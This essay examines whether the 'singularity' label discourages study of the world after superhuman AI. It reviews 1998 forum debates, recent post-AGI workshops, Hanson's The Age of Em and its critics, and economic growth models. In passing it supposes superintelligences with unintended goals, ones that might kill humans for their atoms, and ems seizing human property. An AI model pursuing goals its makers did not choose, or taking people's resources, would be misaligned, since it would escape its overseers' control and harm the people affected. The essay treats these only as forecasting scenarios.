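Clemmensen accepted that demanding a derivation from first principles might be too strict. But he told Hanson that relaxing the standard was dangerous, because humanity's vast store of insight had also produced Christianity, communism and Freudian psychology. A lone superintelligence would probably have no use for banks, and its art might be as different from ours as ours is from a chimpanzee's.

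The point about standards is a good one, because researchers with no observations to correct them can build elaborate theories and agree on them for bad reasons. But this is a reason to criticize such theories carefully, which is itself a way of studying the subject. Clemmensen did this in an email about Hanson's model of the post-singularity world, although he had said he was relatively uninterested in the subject. He noticed that the model depended on two main assumptions, that a superintelligence wants to expand and that there is more than one. He suggested that the second could fail because superintelligences might work out from introspection that all of them would want to merge.

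The exchange supports the charge only a little. It concerns one person, or two with Leitl, on a mailing list for enthusiasts. Clemmensen also gave arguments about minds far more intelligent than ours that would have been just as persuasive without the word "singularity". His interest in the routes to superintelligence went back at least to 1996, so he may have had little interest in the aftermath already and found a justification later. Leitl's reasons were partly practical. He thought people needed models of the approach to the singularity to adjust course along the way, and shouldn't try to forecast too far too soon. Someone could agree with that and still think the later period knowable.

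### Is there a shortage of research?

If the charge is true, we would expect less research on the world after transformative AI than the subject's importance warrants. Most recent work on the subject uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

On 14 July 2025, the computer scientist David Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop on what kind of civilization might follow AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes the talks, several of which included conditional forecasts. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, presented work with Allan Dafoe that used historical parallels to argue that technological competition can pressure states into reducing protections for their own citizens. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game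 theory, which studies how strategies spread when the more successful ones multiply. He found that under some conditions, such as when only two states compete, there are stable outcomes in which citizens keep their welfare. The two speakers disagreed about how competition affects governments, a question that historians and economists can help answer. Neither speaker had to know what a superintelligence would think to address it.

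Duvenaud came away believing that the main forces shaping the future are "not a total mystery", but that "speculation by experts is undersupplied, maybe because it looks relatively amateurish". He wished he had asked the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones, partly because this would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the thinking was. He thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. The organizers' *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes the best available plan as basically asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold.

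Duvenaud organizes workshops on the subject, so he has some reason to call it neglected, but he is also well placed to know. His testimony is good evidence of a shortage of work on it, but does little to support the charge, because he suggests embarrassment as the cause and doesn't mention people thinking the subject unknowable.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, also found that most methods of forecasting AGI deal mainly with the first of three stages of change, and fewer deal directly with the other two. In the first stage, a capable system exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it in common products and workplaces. In the third, it measurably changes the economy, security or relations between states. The gaps between stages can be long.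 When American factories adopted electricity, productivity across the sector did not rise until two to four decades later. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

This finding is weaker evidence than it appears. Sarma and colleagues were reviewing forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so most of the methods they found would naturally be about arrival. They also say that their review was not systematic, and that language models wrote most of the prose under human direction. They offer a more ordinary explanation for the imbalance, which is that computer scientists typically forecast what machines will be able to do, while economists typically forecast economic change. Some experts do forecast the later stages. In one panel that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median expert expected AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable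 to that of a "technology of the century".

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the routes from AGI to superintelligence, covers only technological progress, as Clemmensen did in 1996. It describes AGI's possible effects on economics, politics, education and psychology as "currently poorly understood" but, unlike Clemmensen, calls for more work on them.

### People who used the word and speculated anyway

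Much of the early speculation about the world after a singularity came from the people who talked about the singularity most, which counts against the charge that such talk creates a mental block. Vinge wrote novels about that world. In the 1998 discussion, Mitchell Porter proposed collecting every scenario anyone had suggested, listing the questions on which they differed, and making a grid with an axis for each question. Six yes-or-no questions would produce 64 cells, and each empty cell would be a scenario that nobody had yet developed. Vinge found the idea attractive.

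Yudkowsky went further, although he also told readers that the event was beyond them. In his contribution to the discussion, he answered the question of what life would be like after the singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered "a series of educated guesses" about that life. It began with a model of how an intelligence explosion might stall. If each gain in intelligence leads to another only half as large, all the gains together add up to twice the first. Yudkowsky expected progress to stall somewhere below human level and then rise sharply past that level.

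He then reduced the fate of humanity to three questions about superintelligences: whether they would still need matter and energy, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade us by force. In his account, we die if they need our atoms and don't value us, but if they value us and won't force us to change, we carry on until we choose to grow. He also listed sixteen ways humans and superintelligences might coexist without the human part of the world changing much. He gave two a "moderate" probability and two a "low" one, and rated the rest from "slightly plausible" to "not plausible".

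He rated it "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences might keep arbitrary goals, perhaps even ones that humans had programmed into them. In the same discussion, Bostrom saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence that only wanted to make as many park benches as possible, except that it was hard to imagine why anybody would build it. A mental block about the future should have prevented the two from arguing over what a superintelligence might want.

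*Singularity Analysis* ends by declaring that the singularity is beyond our comprehension. Yudkowsky also expected evolution, everyday physics and game theory to stop being useful foundations for reasoning about the world after it, while Hanson wanted to use some of those tools. A reader who believed Yudkowsky might well have decided not to study that world, even though Yudkowsky had written thousands of words on the subject himself.

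Published essays about the future also can't show that calling it unknowable stopped nobody from studying it, because anyone who was stopped would have written nothing about it.

Research on the world after AGI has grown quickly since 2025. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* announced a successor to Duvenaud's workshop in San Diego in December 2025, timed to overlap with NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced a third, in Berkeley in May 2026. In April 2026, the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* at ICLR, another major machine-learning conference, told participants to set aside whether AGI would happen and ask what research would still be relevant once it was widely available. In economics, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) identifies a recent generation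 of work on generative and transformative AI, including the possibility of much faster growth.

People kept using the word "singularity" while research on the world after transformative AI grew. Altman put it in the title of his 2025 essay, and a course on AI policy has a session called *The Singularity and The Future*, in which students consider what the future holds and whether a singularity is near. The growth would be surprising if the word strongly deterred people from studying the future.

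A weaker version of the charge, that the name puts people off, could still be true. The four new workshops call their subject "post-AGI", and none has "singularity" in its title. Perhaps the organizers avoided the word because they thought it would deter serious people, in which case McCluskey was right about the name. Or they may have used the term already common among AI researchers. AI also improved greatly over the same period, which would have drawn people to the subject whatever its name.

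### Other explanations for the neglect

Universities may simply not reward the study of the future. Musgrave (2016), a political scientist, made this point in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]*, noting that there are departments of history but none of the future, and that few academics work mainly on the future. Musgrave thought there were good reasons for this, since all the evidence about how societies behave comes from the past, and theorizing without evidence can seem unconstrained. But he thought the subject deserved more than almost no effort, and noted that businesses and governments put more work into it than universities do.

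This applies equally to the future of cities or marriage, so it would explain a shortage of research on the post-AI world even if nobody had ever called that world unknowable. Hanson later made the broader complaint himself, writing in 2016 that people put far more effort into studying the past than the future, even though they can't change the past. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said his book was meant to show that we can study the future by consistently applying standard theories.

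Another possibility is that the people best qualified to study a world with AGI don't expect one. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks economists would take the economics of AGI more seriously if they expected AGI as soon as AI scientists do. An economist who thinks superhuman AI is centuries away doesn't need the unpredictability claim as a reason to work on something else. This explanation also fits the timing, since interest grew as AI improved.

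Disbelief could still be connected to the word "singularity". Broderick warned in 1998 that people might put off thinking about the subject because it seemed too frightening or too silly. If the word makes the topic sound like prophecy, respectable researchers may stay away without considering whether the future is knowable. Duvenaud's remark about looking amateurish would fit this explanation. In that case, the word's reputation would cause the harm, and dropping the claim that the future is unknowable would not help.

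Hanson has also suggested that people who do study the future mostly concentrate on one part of it and neglect the others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argues that far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future focus on AI risk. He would have more of them study other scenarios, roughly in proportion to how likely each is, with extra attention to those with extreme consequences.

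Confident forecasts can also discourage inquiry. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that when people present AGI as certain to bring abundance, they make that future look unavoidable and resistance look futile, which "preempts alternative economic models". This resembles the helplessness that worries Sandberg, but here the cause is people claiming to know a great deal about the future. Telling those people that the future is unknowable might even help.

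Hanson's original complaint, that people rarely examined any single point critically, is the explanation that best fits the 1998 material. That September he added that few of those who expected big, fast changes agreed on what the changes were or why they expected them. Clemmensen produced seven motives, Yudkowsky sixteen scenarios, and Porter a grid to hold everyone's scenarios. They had plenty of ideas about the world after the singularity but seldom examined one long enough to find out whether it was any good. Duvenaud's wish for more precise hypotheses suggests that the problem persisted in 2025.

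### How to test the charge

No published survey, citation count or experiment seems to have tested whether the word "singularity", or the claim that the future is unknowable, discourages people from studying what comes after superhuman AI.

The closest evidence shows that wording affects experts' forecasts of when AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for a 50% chance of full automation of labor, which sounds similar but also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Even when the definition stays the same, asking in different ways can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. These results don't show whether wording also affects experts' willingness to say anything about the world afterwards.

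Counting papers would not settle whether calling the future unknowable stops people from studying it, because authors choose words that suit what they already believe. An article about "the singularity" may say little about the aftermath because its author already thought there was little to say. An experiment could avoid this problem by assigning the words at random.

Researchers could test this charge by inviting economists, political scientists and experienced forecasters to spend a paid hour answering questions about the future. Each person would choose between questions about the world in 2060 if superhuman AI arrives by 2045 and questions about something unrelated, such as world population, for the same pay. Half the invitations would call the AI event "the singularity" and half would call it "the arrival of superhuman AI". Half of each group would also read a sentence saying that nobody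 can know what the world will be like afterwards. It would support McCluskey if the word alone led more people to choose the unrelated questions, and Hanson and Bostrom if the sentence did. The researchers could also count how many AI questions people leave blank, and measure how far their forecasts are from giving every outcome the same probability.

If half of people normally choose the AI questions, and the word or the sentence lowers that to 40%, the researchers would need about 390 people whose invitations include it and 390 whose invitations don't to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Each invitation tests both the word and the sentence, so about 780 people would be enough for the whole experiment.

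The results would measure reluctance over a single hour, whereas Hanson's complaint was about what people do over years. Offering small research grants with the same four wordings would come closer to testing his complaint. Neither version would show that the discouraged people were wrong to give up. If their forecasts would have been no more accurate than assigning every outcome the same probability, the mental block would have done no harm.

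## Predicting from general theory: physical limits, competition, goals and The Age of Em

By the 1850s, physicists knew that an engine taking in heat at 500 kelvin and releasing it at 300 kelvin could turn at most 40% of that heat into work. The same limit applied to the power-station turbines of the next century. People who don't know what technology will lead to superhuman AI can reason in a similar way, from theories that should apply to any technology. Forecasts based on physics are more reliable than those based on economics, though the economic ones are more interesting.

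### What no technology can do

In the 1998 discussion, Nielsen argued that we can rule out some futures even if AI comes to dominate the world. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. Nobody has seen a signal sent into the past, and physicists have other reasons to think it impossible, so even a superintelligence probably can't send signals faster than light. A probe that leaves Earth in 2100 won't reach a star 50 light years away before 2150, whoever designs it.

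Another of Nielsen's examples dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists describe how alike two states are by their overlap, which is 1 if the states are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. Nothing that happens to an isolated system can change the overlap between two states it might be in. If two states have an overlap of 0.5, a pair of copies of one and a pair of copies of the other have an overlap of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A copying machine would have to change the overlap from 0.5 to 0.25, so it can't exist. The researchers needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People may find more limits on future technology by working out what follows from theories they already have.

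Nielsen also mentioned Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what a network of simple logic gates will output, given a compressed description of the network. A one-page description can specify a network of 2^100 gates. At a billion billion gates a second, a computer would need about 40,000 years to evaluate them all. Computer scientists have proved that no method avoids this kind of growth in computing time in every case. Nielsen wrote that this holds for quantum computers too, but the standard proof covers only ordinary ones. A superintelligence could still solve the cases that have shortcuts, and it might rarely need to solve the others.

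These limits are about as certain as any forecast of the post-AI world can be, but Nielsen admitted they were arguably not very interesting. He wasn't sure anyone could say much about social, political or economic institutions. We can't use relativity, for example, to work out whether a superintelligence is more likely to protect people or kill them.

### What technology may eventually make possible

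Bostrom makes a bolder claim, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity*. It holds that if research and development never effectively stop, someone will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour affects which parts fill first, but the whole box will fill if they keep pouring. Similarly, funding one field over another would change when a capability arrives, but it would still arrive eventually if research continued.

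Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that nobody would master it however long they tried. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in other fields continues, for example because of a permanent worldwide ban on one line of research.

Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no dates, and people who gain a capability don't have to use it. The Soviet Union tested a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, but no country keeps one that large today. A forecaster also has to know which technologies are possible. Bostrom recommends studying this through what the engineer Eric Drexler calls "theoretical applied science", the use of simulations and established physical laws to study systems that nobody can build yet. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did something similar when he worked out in 1903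 how much fuel a rocket would need to reach a given speed, more than fifty years before anyone put a satellite into orbit.

The conjecture is one case where a distant state could be easier to predict than the route to it. Bostrom, replying to people who would plan for the future without predicting it, gives the example of a traveller. Observers may not know where she will be an hour after she sets out, but they may be confident that she will have arrived after five hours. To predict this, they need to know where she is going and that nothing will stop her. For technology, the destination is whatever physics allows, and human extinction is one thing that could end the journey early. People who live through the transition to superhuman AI may also care more about what happens during it than about the eventual outcome.

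### One dominant power or many competitors

Bostrom suggested in 1998 that the world after the singularity might be predictable in some detail, because what anyone does with a new capability depends on what they want. He reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Its advanced technology will then enable it to make the world fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time, and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each. Bostrom called these states "attractors" because he expected the world to move toward one of them and stay there. He called the idea the "track hypothesis" because the world would be like a train that could take any of several tracks but would then follow that track to its end.

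The forecast works only if four conditions hold. First, the superintelligence must have the values its makers intended. Bostrom accepted that it might end up with others by accident, but thought this would take a serious mistake. Second, it must keep those values. Bostrom was confident that it would, and rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being will eventually rebel and pursue some worthier goal. Third, one set of values must prevail over its rivals, and fourth, the forecaster must have included that set in the list. If a forecaster gives the first two conditions an 80% chance each and the last two 60% each, and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is only about 23%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the four conditions can be unlikely to hold together even when each is likely on its own.

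If the makers give a superintelligence stable values that they didn't intend, the world will still settle into an attractor, but nobody could have identified it from what the makers wanted. If its values keep changing, there may be no attractor at all. Both problems look more likely now than in 1998. Developers train today's AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing values into them directly, and Hägele and colleagues found that the resulting models often fail inconsistently instead of pursuing one wrong goal.

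The track hypothesis also suits a world with one dominant power better than a world with many. If several independent agents compete, Bostrom expected we could predict some of their behavior from economic rationality. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already argued from natural selection that if agents pass on their values to copies of themselves, the values that lead to the most copies will become common, whether or not anybody likes them.

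For example, suppose 99 agents out of every 100 spend part of their income on leisure, and their numbers grow by 50% a year. The remaining agent spends everything on making copies, so its group doubles every year. After 16 years the two groups are the same size, and after 32 years the copiers outnumber the others by 100 to 1. These growth rates are invented, but anyone who knew the real ones could make the same kind of forecast without understanding how either group thinks.

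Hanson thought this kind of selection was too slow to matter much to humans, who take decades to raise each generation, but could be very fast for minds that can be copied like software. The argument fails if the agents agree to limit copying, or if a ruler forces them to. So forecasters need to estimate how likely competition is to last before they use the argument.

Porter's grid of scenarios could sort these predictions by whether there is a single dominant power or many competitors, and by whether they have the goals their makers intended. Bostrom's track hypothesis covers a single power with intended goals, and his superintelligence that only wants park benches is a single power with unintended ones. Hanson's 1994 article is about many competitors with ordinary human goals. None of these covers many competitors with goals that nobody chose, so that is an obvious case to study next. The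 grid can't show how likely that case is, and Porter warned that models of this kind are only as good as their assumptions.

### Hanson's method in The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is probably the most detailed attempt to derive a post-AI world from standard theory. An em, or whole brain emulation, is software that copies a particular human brain and behaves as that person would. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, model how each type of cell responds to signals, and run the combined model on a fast computer. They wouldn't need to understand how the brain thinks, just as programmers can make a new computer imitate an old one and run its programs without understanding those programs.

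Hanson assumes that ems become cheap, perhaps within a century, while other kinds of AI are still less than halfway to human level. He also assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that people can make only small changes to ems. He applies theories that most experts accept in their fields, including computer science, physics, economics and sociology. When several outcomes seem about equally likely, he chooses the simplest to analyze, so he usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation. He tries to describe what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, because he thinks people need to know this before they can decide what to try to change.

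Hanson's choice of ems makes forecasting much easier. Nobody has data on how superintelligences behave, but an em is psychologically human, so he can use what researchers have learned about human workers, families and cities. In 1994 he compared the arrival of ems to a "crack of dawn" in the fog that usually hides the future.

In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on aleph.se, Sandberg says that scenario planners ordinarily write several stories to cover a range of possibilities, whereas Hanson writes one and fills it with detail. This can mislead readers, because extra details make a story more convincing but less likely. If a scenario has 50 independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 0.5%. But we should still expect 45 to be right, which would make the scenario very useful.

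Hanson accepts that the exact world he describes has much less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring. But he expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the situations that might arise if his key assumptions held, and in at least 10% overall. He told Scientific American that if the future is important enough for a hundred books about different scenarios, every scenario with at least a 1% chance should have one. He also wanted betting markets to estimate which technologies would probably arrive and when. A reader can therefore doubt that ems will ever exist and still judge the book by whether its conclusions follow from its assumptions.

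### Why wages would fall

The book's central argument is that copying would push an em's wage down to nearly the cost of running it. Suppose that the hardware to run an em rents for $1 an hour, and that an em working as a contract lawyer earns $50 an hour (both figures are invented). Anyone who pays for another copy of the lawyer can make up to $49 for each hour it works, so people will make more copies. As the number of lawyers grows, they have to charge less to find clients. Making copies stays profitable until the wage gets close to $1.

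How long this takes depends on how fast factories can make hardware. Suppose the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers quadruples. The number of lawyers must grow 2,500-fold for the wage to fall from $50 to $1. If the supply of hardware for them doubles every month, this will take a little over 11 months.

Hanson gave a fuller version in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* It amounts to a formula:

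W = H + T/N + M

W is the hourly wage and H is the hourly cost of running an em. T is the cost of training one em for the job, and N is the total number of hours its copies work. M is the extra pay needed to get two good ems to compete for the job. If training costs $200,000 and 10,000 copies each work 2,000 hours, training adds only one cent an hour to the wage. M could be much larger if only one em were good at the work, because that em could demand nearly $50.

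Even if most lawyers might hate the idea of thousands of copies of themselves working for $1 an hour, copies of the few who agree to it can fill every job. Hanson made this point in a 1994 article and concluded that a large share of contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person. The argument requires that ems don't organize to keep wages up and that governments don't restrict copying. Hanson thinks governments could prevent the fall in wages only with strong global coordination and a lot of surveillance.

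The result is also imprecise. Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, so in the example an em might earn anything from $1 to $4 an hour. Running for a full day costs $24, so an em would have to work six hours a day at $4 an hour, twelve at $2, and all twenty-four at $1.

Talent would also no longer earn much of a premium. Lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do the job, but a good lawyer costs no more to copy than a good janitor. Hanson infers that ems would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors than we would in a similar situation. Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, quotes this part of the book on Econlib.

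### Growth, cities and working life

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks, whereas today's takes about 15 years. Factories can produce machines as valuable as their own in roughly one to three months, but they can't produce the workers to run them. If they could make workers too, the whole economy might double about that fast. Hanson gets a similar figure by assuming that growth would speed up about as much as it did when people took up farming and again when they took up industry.

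An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. The same growth would take 180 years at today's rate. Hanson doesn't attribute this speed to ems thinking quickly, and he had told Vinge much the same in 1998.

Caplan thinks all this is wildly implausible. In Econlib (2016), he predicted that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks would keep the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. Zoning rules alone might be enough to stop it. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps in growth. He added that a city or nation that removed its bottlenecks might quickly dominate the rest. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for a third, but enough to show that Caplan's near-zero probability is too low. Neither economist estimated how quickly mines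 and power stations, for instance, could expand.

The forecast about cities combines economics with physics. Traffic congestion limits the size of cities today, but ems could meet in virtual reality without traveling, so their cities could be much larger. They would still need to live close together because signals take time to travel. A typical office em might run 1,000 times faster than a human. If it talks to someone 15 kilometers away, light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to go there and back, which feels to the em like a tenth of a second. At much greater distances, conversation would become awkward. Hanson therefore expects most ems to live in a few very dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes take up about half the volume.

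Most em workers would be "spurs", copies made for a short task and then ended or retired. In the earlier example, an em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen costs $24 a day to run, or $3 per hour of work, while a copy that works for eight hours and then ends costs $1 per hour of work. Mental fatigue reduces performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so people need around a tenth of the working day for breaks and shouldn't go much more than an hour or two without one. Hanson concludes from this that many em tasks would take about an hour.

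Ordinary humans could compete for almost no jobs, but those who owned shares or land could become very rich. A $10,000 investment that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would be worth about $41 million after a year. Humans with no assets and nobody to support them would probably starve.

Hanson hopes that ems would leave rich humans alone, much as we don't kill retired people and take their savings. Caplan objected that many em generations would pass in a year. If each had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within a year would be about 40%, which implies roughly 100 generations. Hanson answered that he had offered only "a reasonable hope". He also expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it, and said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that he didn't know what that would be. The book's predictions therefore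 extend only a year or two past the event that was supposed to make prediction impossible.

### Caplan's five random pages

Sandberg suggests testing a scenario like Hanson's by looking for the smallest change in its assumptions that would greatly change the outcome. Caplan offered a candidate in Econlib (2016), where he noted that Hanson usually argues by analogy with people in general but expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan thought employers would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life who never complain.

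Caplan also thought employers would treat ems as slaves. In a July post on Econlib (2016), he argued that employers usually can't tell how much a worker is capable of, but with ems they could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to do their best, and record the results. They could then threaten every later copy with terrible pain if it did any worse. If employers would behave this way, Caplan wrote in another Econlib post (2016), at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy among social science professors who might attempt the same task, and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

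Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to motivate people only in routine physical work, and that nobody thinks torture would make today's most productive people more productive. He also argued that owning slaves brings little profit when wages are low. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and a free one earns $1.10, owning it saves only ten cents an hour. That small saving wouldn't protect ems if cruelty made them even 20% more productive, because employers who used it would drive out those who didn't. The dispute therefore depends on whether cruelty makes ems more productive. Hanson cited research on what makes workers productive, while Caplan objected that little of it covers slaves and pointed to the Soviet Union's captive nuclear scientists.

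Hanson doubted that most of the book depended on how docile ems were, and challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan chose them at random from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and concluded in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, that Hanson was "only 80% wrong". He agreed that ordinary humans could rarely earn wages in competition with ems, and that firms could grow quickly by copying whole teams. He disagreed that ems would form clans with other copies of the same person, because he expected them to belong to their owners' teams.

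Hanson counted differently in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias. Of the 23 passages Caplan had commented on, Hanson set aside four, because Caplan had misread two, said he couldn't judge a third and only disputed a word in the fourth. Caplan accepted seven of the other 19 and rejected twelve, or 63%. Six of the rejections came from the idea that ems would be robot-like, and Hanson said that share would be only 31% without that idea.

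That last figure is generous, because it counts all six of those passages as correct. If we leave them out instead, Caplan rejected six of 13, or 46%. He called three of the seven passages he accepted "very vague, but ok", and vague forecasts are easy to agree with. The test shows how far two economists with similar training disagree about what follows from the same technology, but it can't show how accurate the book is, since there are no ems to compare it with.

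Even so, Caplan mostly accepted the forecasts that depend only on how cheap it is to copy workers, and mostly rejected those that depend on what the workers are like. Changing one assumption about personality removed about a third of the 19 passages but did not change the main conclusion about human wages.

### Alexander's doubts about ems

Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, enjoyed the book but doubted its starting point. Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in the previous twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human level. At that rate, getting all the way there would take 200 to 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson set aside surveys in which hundreds of AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years, yet relied on a few enthusiasts to estimate when brain emulation would be possible.

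In the same Slate Star Codex review, he also argued that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. They built cars without artificial muscles and airplanes without flapping wings. He wrote that researchers were still struggling to simulate a worm with only a few neurons, while AI programs were already beating chess grandmasters. Another review, Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), also said that one of Hanson's most uncertain assumptions was that human-level intelligence would remain hard to understand.

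Alexander then asked what would happen if ems did come first. Hanson assumes people can make small changes to em minds, and Alexander thought employers would quickly use these to suppress sexual desire and wandering thoughts. They might even control the brain's reward system. Ems would be little more than components of what he calls an "Ascended Economy", in which companies run by algorithms sell things to one another and nobody needs human workers, investors or customers. In this world, many competitors pursue goals that nobody chose, which is the case that Bostrom's and Hanson's earlier work left out.

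In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all of the book's main analysis and disagreed only about how likely the em world was and how good it would be. But Alexander also disagreed about how ems would behave. He thought they would no more fall in love than a car would eat hay. Hanson replied that human habits are useful even at work. Breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and workers who ignore office politics often lose out to those who don't. He gave the example of Alexander himself, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist and seemed unlikely to get more done without his other interests.

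Both men used the idea that competition selects whatever works best, but they reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about what works best. Forecasts based on competition generally have this weakness. Alexander noticed that Hanson, who has promoted prediction markets for decades, expects ems to adopt them because a competitive world will move toward the best institutions. Another economist with different favorite reforms might have predicted that the same world would adopt those instead.

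### What carries over to other kinds of AI

Developers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 by training them on large amounts of text and other data, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Alexander was right about which technology would come first, and Hanson's estimate that ordinary AI would take centuries already looks badly wrong. But many of the book's conclusions don't depend on ems having human minds.

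| Hanson's conclusion | What it depends on | Does it apply to AI that isn't an emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | Cheap copying, competition and plentiful hardware | Yes, for work that the AI does as well as people |
| The economy doubles every few weeks | Factories that can make workers as fast as machines | Yes, if the AI can do nearly all work, but Caplan's bottlenecks apply too |
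| Most workers are short-lived copies | The cost of running workers while they rest | Partly: copying is just as easy, but the AI needs no rest |
| Most workers live in a few dense cities | Fast minds that need to talk without delay | Partly: signals take as long, but the AI may have less need to talk |
| Workers take a break every hour or two | Human fatigue | No |
| Workers form clans, marry and practice religion | Human personality | No |

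Hanson had earlier made the argument about wages, without relying on ems, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He found that machines at first raise human wages by making people more productive, but can eventually lower them by taking over most jobs. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion for AGI, if companies can add AI workers much faster than other kinds of capital. Economists have since developed such models much further.

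Today's AI is much less like a human than an em would be, so by Hanson's reasoning people should lose their jobs more gradually than in his book. He told MIT IDE that ems are such close substitutes for humans that if they were better at any jobs, they would probably be better at almost all of them. When machines are very unlike humans, he said, it is more plausible that humans and machines will each keep many jobs that they do best.

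Caplan's version of the em world is in some ways closer to what happened. He imagined workers who are owned, have no property and want to do a good job for the people who made them. Developers now train AI systems to be helpful and follow instructions, though not always successfully, and the systems own nothing. Caplan's audit is therefore a rough guide to how much of the book might apply to today's AI systems. He accepted seven of the 19 passages, three because they were too vague to dispute.

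By Hanson's rule, human-level AI that doesn't copy brains also deserved a book, since the surveys Alexander mentioned gave it far more than a 1% chance. Readers could then have compared the two books and seen that cheap copying lowers wages in both scenarios, but that workers need hourly breaks only if they are copies of human brains.

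## Economic and institutional models of a world with human-level AI

Economists can model human-level AI without knowing what it will think about, as long as they know what work it can do and at what cost. Even so, their forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about what happens when AI can do most kinds of work but not all of them.

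### Output when some tasks stay scarce

Almost everything people produce takes many different tasks. Building a house involves designing it, getting a permit, buying timber and putting on the roof, and free designs are no use without a roofer. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one task can replace another. If it is 0.5 and one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, producers use only about 5% more of it relative to the others, so its share of their spending falls. If it is above 1, they use so much more of the cheaper task that its share of spending rises.

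Consider an economy with ten equally important tasks, one worker on each, and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is then the harmonic mean of the ten amounts:

Y = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

Here Y is output, x₁ is how much of the first task gets done, and so on. At the start every x is 1, so Y is 1. If AI then makes the supply of nine of the tasks unlimited, while the tenth worker carries on as before, those nine add nothing to the sum, and Y = 10/1 = 10. Output has risen tenfold, and it can't rise any further however good AI becomes at those nine tasks.

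Most of the gain in output comes from the early improvements in productivity. If AI makes nine of ten tasks ten times as productive, output rises 5.3-fold, and if it makes them a hundred times as productive, output rises 9.2-fold. Even a ten-billion-fold improvement still keeps the increase just under tenfold. But if AI can do the tenth task too, this limit disappears, and a thousandfold improvement in all ten tasks raises output a thousandfold.

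The ceiling depends heavily on the assumptions. If the nine displaced workers retrain and join the tenth, output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. If they don't, output rises ten-thousandfold with an elasticity of 0.8 but only about doubles with an elasticity of 0.25. With an elasticity of 1 or above, there is no ceiling, because enough of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

A ceiling on output also doesn't prevent fast growth before output reaches it. An economy that grows tenfold in 20 years averages about 12% growth a year, while one that takes 50 years averages less than 5%.

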